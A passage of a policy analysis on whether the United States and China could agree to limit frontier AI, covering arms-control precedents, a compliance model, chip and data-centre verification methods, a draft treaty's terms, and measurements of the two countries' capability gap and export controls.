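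China has never accepted a negotiated limit on how many nuclear weapons it may have, in these treaties or any other. It refused to join American-Russian arms talks during Trump's first term, arguing that it had only hundreds of warheads while the other two had thousands. The refusal makes sense for a smaller power. A ratio like Japan's in 1922 would have fixed China in third place, and an equal ceiling would have required either huge American cuts or a huge Chinese buildup. Inspectors might also have helped an attacker find China's small force, and Stalin had a similar worry in 1946.

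The argument has become weaker as China's arsenal has grown. If the size of the gap were the only obstacle, Beijing should have become more interested in limits, yet in July 2024 it suspended arms control talks with Washington over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Beijing can also withhold such talks over other disputes, and it could do the same with AI talks.

The test ban is the best evidence that China will sometimes accept a limit that leaves it behind. When China signed in 1996, it had carried out only about 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000, so the ban preserved a large American advantage in experience. China finished a last series of tests before signing, and staying out would have damaged its standing with countries without nuclear weapons. The United States has since questioned some activity at China's test site, and China denies breaking its commitment.

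McGuire calls China's record of keeping arms control commitments poor, but his article doesn't describe any particular violation or name the military strategists he cites. Their description of arms control as a "struggle" is weak evidence by itself, because Communist Party writers use that word for diplomacy and much else. Their claim that arms concessions helped bring down the Soviet Union is more revealing, and some Soviet officers agreed with it, including General Viktor Starodubov, who called his memoir *From Disarmament to Capitulation*.

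The Soviet evidence points more the other way. In January 1986 Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary that the country could revive only if it shed the burden of the arms race. On this view, economic decline led to the concessions. The strategists' version may still influence Beijing, but Gorbachev overruled his generals and Katō overruled his admirals, so military writings are an uncertain guide to what a political leader will sign.

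McGuire also says that Chinese leaders have never been through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. They came fairly close in 1969, when border fighting with the Soviet Union led senior leaders to leave Beijing for fear of a nuclear attack. They responded by digging shelters and improving relations with Washington, but did not turn to arms control, perhaps because they feared a deliberate attack more than a disaster that neither side wanted.

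### What six cases can prove

The last column of the table is a judgement about each case, and historians could reasonably dispute several of the entries.

| Case | Balance of power | Leaders' fear of catastrophe | Means of checking | Outcome | What seems to have mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Britain ahead in ships, the United States in building capacity | Low | Watching ships and shipyards | Limits on battleships until 1936, and a race in cruisers | Cost, and agreement about who would win |
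| Baruch Plan, 1946 | American atomic monopoly, large Soviet army | Low in Moscow, mixed in Washington | UN ownership and inspection, never tried | No deal | Each side thought time favoured it |
| Hotline and Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Large American lead | High | Detecting tests from outside | Both lasted, but the arms race continued | Fear, after years of talks |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | Near parity | Moderate | Satellites and other remote means | Missile defences stayed small, warheads multiplied | Parity, and doubts about missile defence |
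| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Near parity | Low | None | Large secret Soviet programme | Signing cost little |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Near parity overall, Soviet economy in trouble | High | Inspectors on site | 2,692 missiles destroyed, treaty ended in 2019 | Gorbachev's aims, helped by American pressure |

The failure of the Baruch Plan shows that overwhelming strength does not guarantee a deal. SALT I shows that a deal does not require such strength, and the Washington Naval Treaty shows that it does not require fear of catastrophe. Strength and fear may still make deals more likely, but six cases are too few to show by how much, especially when several causes occurred together, as in the 1980s.

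The cases cannot show the odds of success either. Five of the six ended in a signed agreement, but all six are famous because governments negotiated seriously, and the list leaves out rivals that never tried. The cases also concern ships, missiles and laboratories that governments owned or could close, whereas private companies build most frontier AI.

Even with those limits, a pattern appears. In most of the signed agreements, the parties gave up things they expected to lose, could not afford or no longer valued much. The INF Treaty is the main exception, and it required a leader willing to defy his own armed forces. In 1946 Washington and Moscow each asked the other to give up what it wanted most. In that respect, frontier AI in late 2026 looks more like the bomb than like the missile defences of 1972.

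## What would make an AI agreement hold once signed

A government that prefers a deal to a race has a reason to sign one, but after signing it has to keep deciding whether to comply. The temptation to break an AI deal would be strong, because a government might benefit from a violation within months.

### When it pays to comply

Let V be what a government gets from keeping the deal, G what it gets from cheating without detection, and P what it gets if the other side detects the cheating in time to respond. If the chance of detection is d, cheating is worth dP + (1 − d)G on average. The government does at least as well by complying when this is no more than V, which gives the condition

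d ≥ (G − V)/(G − P)

If V = 0.5, G = 0.9 and P = 0.2, the chance of detection has to be at least 57% to deter cheating. These numbers are arbitrary, like those in the bargaining model, and are not estimates. If the punishment is milder and a government that gets caught still ends up with 0.4, the chance has to be 80%. If it ends up with 0.5, the same as it gets from complying, only certain detection will deter it. Making the deal more attractive also helps. With V = 0.6 and P back at 0.2, a 43% chance is enough.

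A violation has to be detected before the violator benefits from it, so d depends on the break-out time. Suppose the other side has a 20% chance each month of discovering a violation. Its chance of discovering one in time is 59% if break-out takes four months, just above the 57% needed, but only 36% if it takes two. To reach 57%, the monthly chance would have to be about 35% for a two-month break-out, but only 7% for a year-long one. Slowing a potential violator down can therefore help a deal as much as monitoring that country more closely.

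### Why a state might refuse inspectors even if it complies

Governments seldom raise d by letting inspectors go anywhere, even though this could prove that they were complying. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why. In the paper's model, one state could arm in secret, while the other watches and can respond by attacking or building up its own forces. The watching state needs to see enough to catch cheating, but if it learns too much about its rival's weaknesses, it may gain more by exploiting them than by keeping the deal.

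In this model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying. However strong the temptation to cheat, the inspected state could accept inspections so thorough that it had little hope of hiding anything. Deals fail when any inspection thorough enough to reassure one side would also reveal enough to endanger the other.

The paper's starkest example is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore never reassured Washington, and that failure contributed to the 2003 war.

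Coe and Vaynman expect the problem to be worst when the restricted item is small, quick to produce, similar to civilian goods and kept near other secrets. Frontier AI fits this description, which makes a deal harder. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) add that states don't want limits on a technology's military uses to restrict its valuable civilian ones. One data centre may serve banks, hospitals and an army, and an inspector who checks a company's training run may learn how the company trains its models. Washington would worry mostly about such commercial secrets. Beijing conceals much more about its government and armed forces, so it might fear foreign inspectors even at sites that follow the rules.

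Inspections can also make a deal less worth keeping. If they expose Chinese secrets and so lower V from 0.5 to 0.4, the chance of detection needed to keep China in the deal rises from 57% to 71%. The best checks would reveal chips and training runs but little else.

### What each check can catch

The first task is to find out who has the chips. New ones are fairly easy to track because few companies make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. China's own smaller supply chain would also need inspectors, but nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today.

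Chips already in use are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and the rest to small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. The two governments could trace more of them with sales records and police powers, but each would have to trust the other to search its own territory honestly.

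Some tools for chip accounting already exist. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates remote video inspection of data centres as relatively established. It also proposes audits of the computing capacity that cloud companies rent out, which export officials don't yet use but could carry out with existing technology. These methods only detect violations, so stopping them would require separate enforcement. The paper suggests testing the methods on export controls first, as practice for an international agreement. That would show whether the technology works, but not whether Beijing would agree to its use, because Washington imposes export controls without China's consent.

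Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check what the chips are being used for. Training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one does, so inspectors can measure network traffic and power use to help tell the two apart. They can also install tamper-proof cameras, or repeat a piece of declared work and compare the results. If they still have doubts, they can have the chips switched off, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider a reliable last resort. The weakness of these inspections is that they reveal nothing about undeclared data centres.

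On-site inspection can use existing technology, but methods of checking compliance without letting foreign inspectors into the building are less mature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. That figure comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who disguises the work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre and the outside world, without needing processors that both sides trust. This would give inspectors raw evidence of computing, but they would still have to work out whether the operator had complied with the agreement.

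Governments can use satellites and electricity records to find undeclared sites. A large data centre gives off heat and needs cooling equipment that is visible from above. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect sites that use more than about 10 megawatts but might miss those that use less. Ansari rates coarse power monitoring as ready to use, but this method can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and no published study shows how often it would raise a false alarm.

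A ten-megawatt data center is just too small for satellites to find reliably, yet it could run about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. One draft treaty would set a strict cap of 10²⁴ operations per training run. The site could reach that cap in about 28 hours and perform a hundred times as many operations in about four months, although a model of that size might not bring a decisive advantage.

Engineers could also build checks into the chips. One design would use less than 1% of a chip's area for thousands of tiny circuits that let the chip work only while it has a valid licence. Another puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof case to monitor everything that enters and leaves the chip. H100s already count their operations, but their owners can access the counters through the firmware, so the counters wouldn't stop a determined cheat. Ansari thinks governments should, like nuclear inspectors,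 aim for hardware that reveals tampering rather than hardware that makes it impossible.

On-chip checks are the least ready of these methods. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. If companies started at the end of 2026, the checks would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, older chips would go unchecked unless engineers found a way to retrofit them.

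People are the best source on work that leaves few physical traces. A scientist might report a secret training run that no satellite could see. The chance of a report depends heavily on how many people know about the work. Suppose each person on a secret project has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in any month, independently of the others. The monthly chance of at least one report is 63% with 200 people, but only 10% with 20. A small, carefully chosen military team would probably be more loyal, which would lower the chance further.

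Whistleblowing needs laws and safe channels more than technology. Fist and colleagues want Congress to protect whistleblowers and require companies to report incidents. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models they use only internally. These reports would also supply the information that an incident channel needs. A Chinese scientist who reported a violation to foreigners would take a far greater risk, which no American law could remove.

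Verification doesn't have to depend on a single check. If five independent checks each had a 5% chance of exposing a violation in a given month, together they would have a 23% chance. But keeping a secret project small weakens several checks at once, because a small site uses less power, looks more like an ordinary building and employs fewer people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly expects governments to know about large clusters of chips but notes that covert violators might use small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous models require less compute, the search for hidden chips will fail before the other parts of verification do. The eight proposals they compared gave more attention to monitoring known sites than to this search.

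### How one draft treaty would work

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three co-authors drafted in 2025, combines most of these checks. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. That is close to a halt, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had already used about three times as much to train its V3 model. Further training of existing models would be capped at 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so a Chinese inspector could stop an American company from training even a fairly small model.

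Every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored building within 120 days. Smaller groups could remain unmonitored because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need two years to reach the banned level. Owners would keep their chips, but governments would have to give 14 days' notice before anyone moved them.

A country that suspected a secret site could ask the agreement's Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, for a challenge inspection. The host would then have 24 hours to let inspectors in. Each country would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year.

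But the Council can approve an inspection only by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto an inspection of its own sites. Each could also block a formal finding that it had broken the rules. This weakens the draft in the disputes that matter most. A veto would at least look suspicious, and both countries could still monitor each other with satellites and spies. However, by Coe and Vaynman's logic, a state that had done nothing wrong might also refuse an inspection, so a veto would not prove a violation.

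If the Council can't act, a member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may act alone. It should normally try sanctions first. As a last resort, it could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb a data centre. The other members would promise not to treat this as aggression. The member would have to explain its reasons publicly and stop once the danger had passed. So between Washington and Beijing, the draft's final safeguard is the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe, with some rules added.

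### Better algorithms and a fixed cap

A cap on training compute allows stronger models every year, because researchers keep getting the same ability from less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. The table applies that rate to their two main limits.

| Years after signing | A run at the cap matches a signing-day run of | Cap needed to hold ability steady | Largest unmonitored group needed to hold ability steady |
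|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.3 H100s |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 H100s |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 of an H100 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 0.07 of an H100 |

Within three years, inspectors would have to keep track of individual chips. After just over four years, the cap would have to be below 10²², the level at which monitoring begins in the draft. Training efficiency can also improve in jumps. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, made training about seven times more efficient.

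The draft addresses this by restricting the research too, including work on more efficient training and better chips. If this reduced the yearly gain from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, the five-year gain would be a factor of about 8 instead of 243. But a few people with ordinary computers can do some of this research. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors interview researchers, check where they work and place auditors in certain organisations. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only hundreds are critical, so tracking the most important ones might be feasible. Many governments would still find such monitoring of scientists alarming.

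Lowering the cap regularly would be less intrusive. Under the draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. Either country could therefore let the cap weaken by doing nothing. If the cap instead fell automatically on a schedule unless both agreed to stop, the side that wanted looser limits would have to persuade the other.

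### When to relax the limits, and how to leave

Companies and governments will accept a cap more readily if they can see how it might end. Finke recommends a fixed five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to deal with rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the parties couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the deal for two more years or let it end.

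Finke leaves the conditions open because nobody yet knows what would show that it was safe to continue. One option is to ask a council of experts, but governments might not accept its judgement. Another is to wait for a period without serious accidents, but somebody who wanted to keep the limits could cause one, and a good record with weak models proves little about stronger ones. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer took a similar two-stage approach, with states first agreeing to study the problem, but Finke would apply limits from the start because AI moves much faster. He acknowledges that companies expecting the deal to expire at the end of its fixed term could prepare to race the moment it did.

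A country could leave before the term ended if extraordinary events forced it to, with four months' notice. Finke derives this period from a scenario in which a country outside the deal obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins to build a data centre. Members would need to be out of the deal in time to stay ahead of that country, and the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months. If every country capable of frontier AI had joined, he would omit the withdrawal clause.

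Four months' notice may suit that scenario, but it would leave Washington only four months to react if China withdrew. A government could build data centres for permitted uses, then give notice and start a forbidden training run the day its obligations ended. The Washington Naval Treaty could have a two-year notice period partly because battleships took years to build. Scher and colleagues propose 12 months' notice and would require a departing country to disable its large clusters or give up control of them. That would prevent a sudden race, but neither superpower is likely to give up its chips when it leaves. Limiting how many chips each side may stockpile would be a more plausible way to slow a country that left.

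### Who would punish a violation

Detection deters cheating only if a response follows. If inspectors have an 80% chance of discovering a violation in time, but the injured government responds to only 60% of the violations they discover, a cheater has a 48% chance of facing a response, which is below the 57% in the first example. Washington's reluctance in 2025 to punish Chinese cyberespionage during the trade truce shows how a government can hold back. The injured government may also have to keep its evidence secret, because publishing it could reveal how it found the violation and make the next one harder to detect.

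Finke assumes that damage to a violator's reputation would be the main deterrent. This seems weak for great powers, particularly if a violation could win them a decisive advantage. The simplest material response is for the injured side to drop its own cap, though that would restart the race. A smaller response, such as holding back the next shipment of chips or rare earths, is more credible because a government could carry it out without destroying the deal. In the longer term, each country might hold a key that could shut down the other's data centres. That would make punishment almost automatic, but it requires on-chip controls that don't exist yet, and both armed forces would surely worry about a rival having that power.

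Punishing too quickly is also dangerous. Coe and Vaynman's model has no false alarms, but real monitoring would. With a 1% chance of a false alarm each month, a five-year deal would have a 45% chance of at least one. The Scher draft gives an accused country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. That delay adds little risk if break-out takes four months.

### Elections and quarrels over other subjects

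A five-year deal signed in 2027 would last until 2032, well into the next president's term. A formal treaty would need approval from two-thirds of the senators voting, and therefore support from both parties. Trump could avoid the Senate by signing an executive agreement, but his successor could abandon it just as easily. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement, left it, rejoined and then gave notice that it would leave again. Senate approval wouldn't guarantee that a deal lasts either, since presidents withdrew from the ABM and INF treaties after the Senate had approved them.

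An American law would bind American AI companies more firmly than the president's signature. Congress passed such a law in 1998 to make American industry comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. A law that capped training runs would remain in force under a new president until Congress repealed it, but it would need a clause suspending the cap if China left the deal. A similar Chinese law would be less reassuring to foreigners, who would have little reason to think it bound the Communist Party's leaders or the military. Inspections in China would have to provide the assurance that courts and a free press partly provide in the United States.

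Disputes about other subjects can also stop the inspections. A year after invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War*. New START has since expired. China suspended nuclear talks in 2024 because of a dispute over Taiwan. The United States and China could agree to continue checks on AI during such disputes, which might protect the checks from a dispute over tariffs but probably not from a war over Taiwan.

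### Other countries and published models

The United States and China could start an agreement by themselves, but other countries would soon need to join. Scher and colleagues think the next most advanced country would probably catch up within a couple of years if nobody stopped it. Their draft agreement would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside it and let members keep both under supervision, which would be a strong reason to join. But the two governments would need help from Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, whose companies make essential chips, memory and chipmaking machines.

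Taiwan is the most awkward case, because Beijing claims it and would not want to sign a treaty with it as a state. Nuclear safeguards offer a precedent. Taiwan is not a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an arrangement that includes the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chip factories.

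Nobody can recall a published model once people have downloaded it. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more training compute than the draft's cap, and developers had released many of them openly. The lower limit on further training would stop major improvements to these models on monitored chips, but people could keep using the existing versions. A deal would also need a rule on future releases. If one side published its best permitted models, everyone outside the deal would have a better starting point, and the break-out time would shrink.

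Existing models become a bigger problem if they can do AI research themselves. In 2025, Scher and colleagues concentrated on training because the models of the time did not obviously seem capable of advancing the field much on their own. Amodei's account of 2026, in which AI increasingly helps to build its successors, makes that a riskier assumption. Inspectors might have to monitor what existing models are doing as well as whether anyone is training new ones, and Scher and colleagues expect monitoring existing models to be much harder. A cap on training alone will therefore achieve less the longer the two governments wait.

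### What the two governments would need

An incident channel, or hotline, needs only the first three conditions below. A limit on capability needs all ten, in roughly this order.

1. A text that both governments publish and understand in the same way, with definitions of an incident or a training run. *Hotline and capability limit.*
2. Laws that make AI companies report to their own government quickly. *Hotline and capability limit.*
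3. Rules that protect whatever secrets each side learns about the other. *Hotline and capability limit.*
4. The power for each government to stop its own companies and its own armed forces from training a forbidden model. *Capability limit only.*
5. An agreed count of existing chips and a way to follow new ones. *Capability limit only.*
6. A high enough chance of detecting cheating within the break-out time, without inspections so intrusive that one side would rather leave. *Capability limit only.*
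7. A punishment that the injured side could impose without its rival's consent and would be willing to use, after a short period for explanations. *Capability limit only.*
8. A cap that falls as algorithms improve, with agreed conditions for raising it and enough notice before anyone leaves. *Capability limit only.*
9. Domestic laws that would survive a change of leadership, and inspections that would continue during other disputes. *Capability limit only.*
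10. Cooperation from the countries that make chips and equipment, and a common rule on publishing models. *Capability limit only.*

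## Measuring the lead and whether Beijing accepts it

The conditions for a lasting deal matter only if both governments want one. McGuire thinks Beijing will want one once it stops expecting to catch up, while Goldstein and Salib think it would sign while nearly equal to the United States. To judge between them, a policymaker needs to know how far ahead the United States is and what Chinese leaders believe about that lead. The main indicators are the gap between the two countries' best models, their shares of the world's AI chips, the rules on selling those chips, and Beijing's behaviour.

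### How many months behind

Analysts usually measure the capability gap by finding when American models first did as well as a given Chinese model. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests of ability. It finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Finke's seven-month figure comes from Epoch's average for that period.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ and each question has a difficulty δ. The model's chance of answering correctly is

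1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI (2026) fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It concluded in May that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. McGuire gives no source for his figure of eight months, but it matches this one.

Two newer assessments cover GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as equal in overall ability to an OpenAI model from December 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with the best American models on cyber tasks and found that the gap, which was six to ten months for most of 2025, had narrowed, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models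 may fall behind* (2026) reported the most recent estimate, Epoch's comparison of Z.ai's next model with Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models of each country since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, in five fields | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber tasks | About 4 months |
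| UK AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, relayed by Ahmed, November 2026 | GLM-5.3 and Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

Ahmed also warns that the gap could grow to nine months, but this is a projection.

These figures depend heavily on release dates, because new models appear only every few weeks or months, as the blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out. In July 2025, the Chinese company Alibaba released a model that scored 145.3 on Epoch's index. American models had passed that level in March or April, so China was three to four months behind. The Chinese models that Epoch scored later that year did no better, so by mid-December the gap was eight or nine months. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch finds that the frontier gains about 14 points a year, so its range for DeepSeek-V3.2, 141.0 to 147.2, covers more than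 five months of progress.

The measured lead also depends on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. CAISI picked its tests in advance and included some that developers could not have seen. On a private test of software skills, V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls, so its figures need an independent check. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI's chart showed the gap widening, while an index from the company Artificial Analysis showed it holding fairly steady.

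How Moonshot's Kimi K3 compares with American models depends on the test. It took first place on a popular coding leaderboard within hours of its release in July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it trailed the strongest American models at hacking. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. In 41 tasks that involved exploiting software flaws, it never ran its own code on the target, which the best American models did about 20 times. These tests were preliminary, but hacking ability probably matters more to the two governments than a coding leaderboard does.

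The gap looks smallest when expressed as a percentage. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index described its 2.7% gap of March 2026 as "effectively closed". The figure comes from Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. In *United States vs China*, Heffernan (2026) puts the leading American model at 1,503 points and the leading Chinese model at 1,464. On a standard rating scale of this kind, a 39-point lead means winning about 56% of comparisons. The 2.7% figure means little because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce the gap to 1.6% without changing the win rate. On CAISI's harder tests, GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points, which makes the American model's odds of solving a given task more than 12 times higher.

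A change from seven months to six or eight could easily be noise. A gap of more than 12 months would mean much more if both Epoch and CAISI found it and it lasted through two major Chinese releases, though it would still be well short of McGuire's 18 months. A gap of less than three months on tests developers had never seen would be good evidence of near parity. Neither result would cover models companies haven't released.

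### Open models and Chinese models

News reports often treat the gap between open and closed models as a gap between China and the United States. Anyone can download an open model's weights, while a closed model is available only through a service its developer controls. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that since January the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

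Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models but also build closed ones. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max in July and called it the most powerful in its series. Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models closed. If so, open models will seem to fall behind even if China does not. An American company could also publish a very strong open model, which would narrow the gap between open and closed models without any Chinese progress.

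The four-month figure is also imprecise. Epoch put the same gap at 8 points on its index, which would take about seven months to gain at the frontier's average pace. The closed models had probably just made a jump, which left the open models further behind in ability than a four-month lag usually would.

The open-model gap is still useful for roughly estimating how soon criminals could download abilities that only a few American companies have today. That matters for an agreement on misuse, but the gap is a poor guide to how Beijing rates its chances.

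### Who makes the chips and who has them

Estimates of China's share of AI computing power range from 2% to 15%. They conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things.

| Claim | What it measures | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| China will produce about 2% as much as US firms (McGuire) | New computing power in 2026 | 50 times |
| Huawei will produce 4% as much as Nvidia (Anthropic) | New computing power in 2026, one company on each side | 25 times |
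| The United States has about 16 times as much (Institute for Progress, relayed by Heffernan) | Compute for training models | 16 times |
| China holds 15% of world capacity and the United States 75% (Nicolas Miailhe, in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*) | Existing computing capacity | 5 times |

The first two claims are consistent because Google and Amazon also make AI chips. If Nvidia made half of America's new computing power and Huawei made nearly all of China's, then 4% of Nvidia's output would be about 2% of the American total.

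The 15% figure is much higher because it covers all the chips China already has, including years of imports as well as its own. Miailhe gives no source for it. Epoch's chip count, described in the previous section, attributed about 5.5% of the world's frontier AI chips directly to China and another 17% or so to small or unknown owners, so 15% is possible but unproven. Such figures can also miss the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which may count towards Malaysia's share or an American owner's.

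China's share of existing chips will fall if it has to rely on its own factories. Suppose the United States has 75 units of computing power and China has 15. If American companies double their stock in a year and China adds only 2% as much as they do, China will have 16.5 units to America's 150. China's computing power would go from a fifth of the American total to about a ninth.

Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's is therefore the figure to watch. Anthropic cites an analysis of the two companies' plans that projects this share will drop from 4% in 2026 to 2% in 2027. If it rose to 10%, China would have a much more realistic hope of catching up. A Chinese breakthrough in making high-bandwidth memory would also matter, since Anthropic says China can't yet make it at scale. But these percentages compare raw processing speed, so they may not reflect improvements in memory or software that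 let Chinese engineers get more out of each chip.

### Licences, smuggling and rented chips

The Commerce Department keeps individual licences confidential, so the public learns about H200 sales mostly from officials and from Nvidia's accounts. The Straits Times reports that Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" on 20 November. He thought China was trying to build its own chip industry and was probably many years behind.

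Low orders have other possible explanations. Beijing may have discouraged companies from buying, or the companies may distrust chips that have to pass through the United States for testing. The companies may also have had something better, because smuggled and rented chips can be newer than the H200. New American rules on renting should help show which explanation is right. If Chinese companies lose much of their rented computing power and still don't order H200s, Beijing probably means to do without American chips. If orders jump, it will seem more likely that other sources had been meeting the demand.

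Smuggling is the hardest part to measure, since the number of known cases depends on how hard officials look. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a computing company in Singapore, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Bessent said in November 2026 that Commerce had been late to restrict exports to it. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. A period with few known smuggling cases may therefore reflect Washington's effort to protect the trade truce rather than a drop in smuggling.

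The November rule on overseas data centres took effect on the 19th. It applies to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at about 750 Nvidia H100s or H200s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that linked data centres count together towards the threshold and that the rule covers access through an intermediary.

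The threshold allows useful work but not frontier training. At the speeds in the previous section, 750 H100s could reach the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ operations in about 16 days. A training run as large as Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 would take the same chips nearly three years.

Officials will review licence applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so the rule could turn out strict or lenient. The number of approvals will be a better measure of its strictness than its text. How much computing power Chinese companies can still use a year later matters more than the number of new controls announced.

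### Why tighter controls are hard to read

If McGuire is right, the November rule brings a deal nearer, because a China with less computing power should eventually lower its estimate of its chances. But by Goldstein and Salib's reasoning, the rule could push a deal away, because it gives Beijing more reason to see American safety proposals as part of a plan to hold it back. Goldstein and Salib could still welcome the rule as something to trade, but only if Washington were willing to lift it.

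The timing doesn't settle which of these Washington intended. The administration issued the rule on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that he often threatens or punishes Beijing over technology before such meetings, which suggests the rule was meant as leverage. But the same report says the Commerce Department was under pressure to show it was cracking down on smuggling. The department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Bessent is therefore involved in both the rule and the AI talks and could link the two, though he has not publicly offered to relax the rule in return for limits on AI.

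The talks continued through the first few days. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, and reached their understanding on military AI. The understanding shows that Beijing would accept a modest statement despite the new controls, but not that it would accept a binding deal. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the new controls to test the relationship.

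Whether Washington can reverse a control is a better sign of whether a deal is feasible than how strict the control is. The president can relax the November rule through licences or a new regulation. He would find it harder to trade away restrictions that Congress had written into law. The House has passed a bill on remote access, and some senators want Congress to review licences for advanced chips. If such bills became law without a way for China to earn relief, they would add to the pressure that McGuire wants but make a deal based on exchange less likely.

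The next year should also help test McGuire's prediction that tighter controls will widen the gap. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Washington and the American laboratories moved in the same month to block smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation. Heffernan cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the lead would be about 13 months without distillation, which is close to ChinaTalk's estimate. If the crackdown works and the gap still stays near seven months through 2027, Chinese laboratories probably depend less on American models and chips than McGuire thinks. If the gap grows towards 13 months, his prediction about the technology will have been right, but Beijing may not respond as he expects.

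### What Beijing seems to expect

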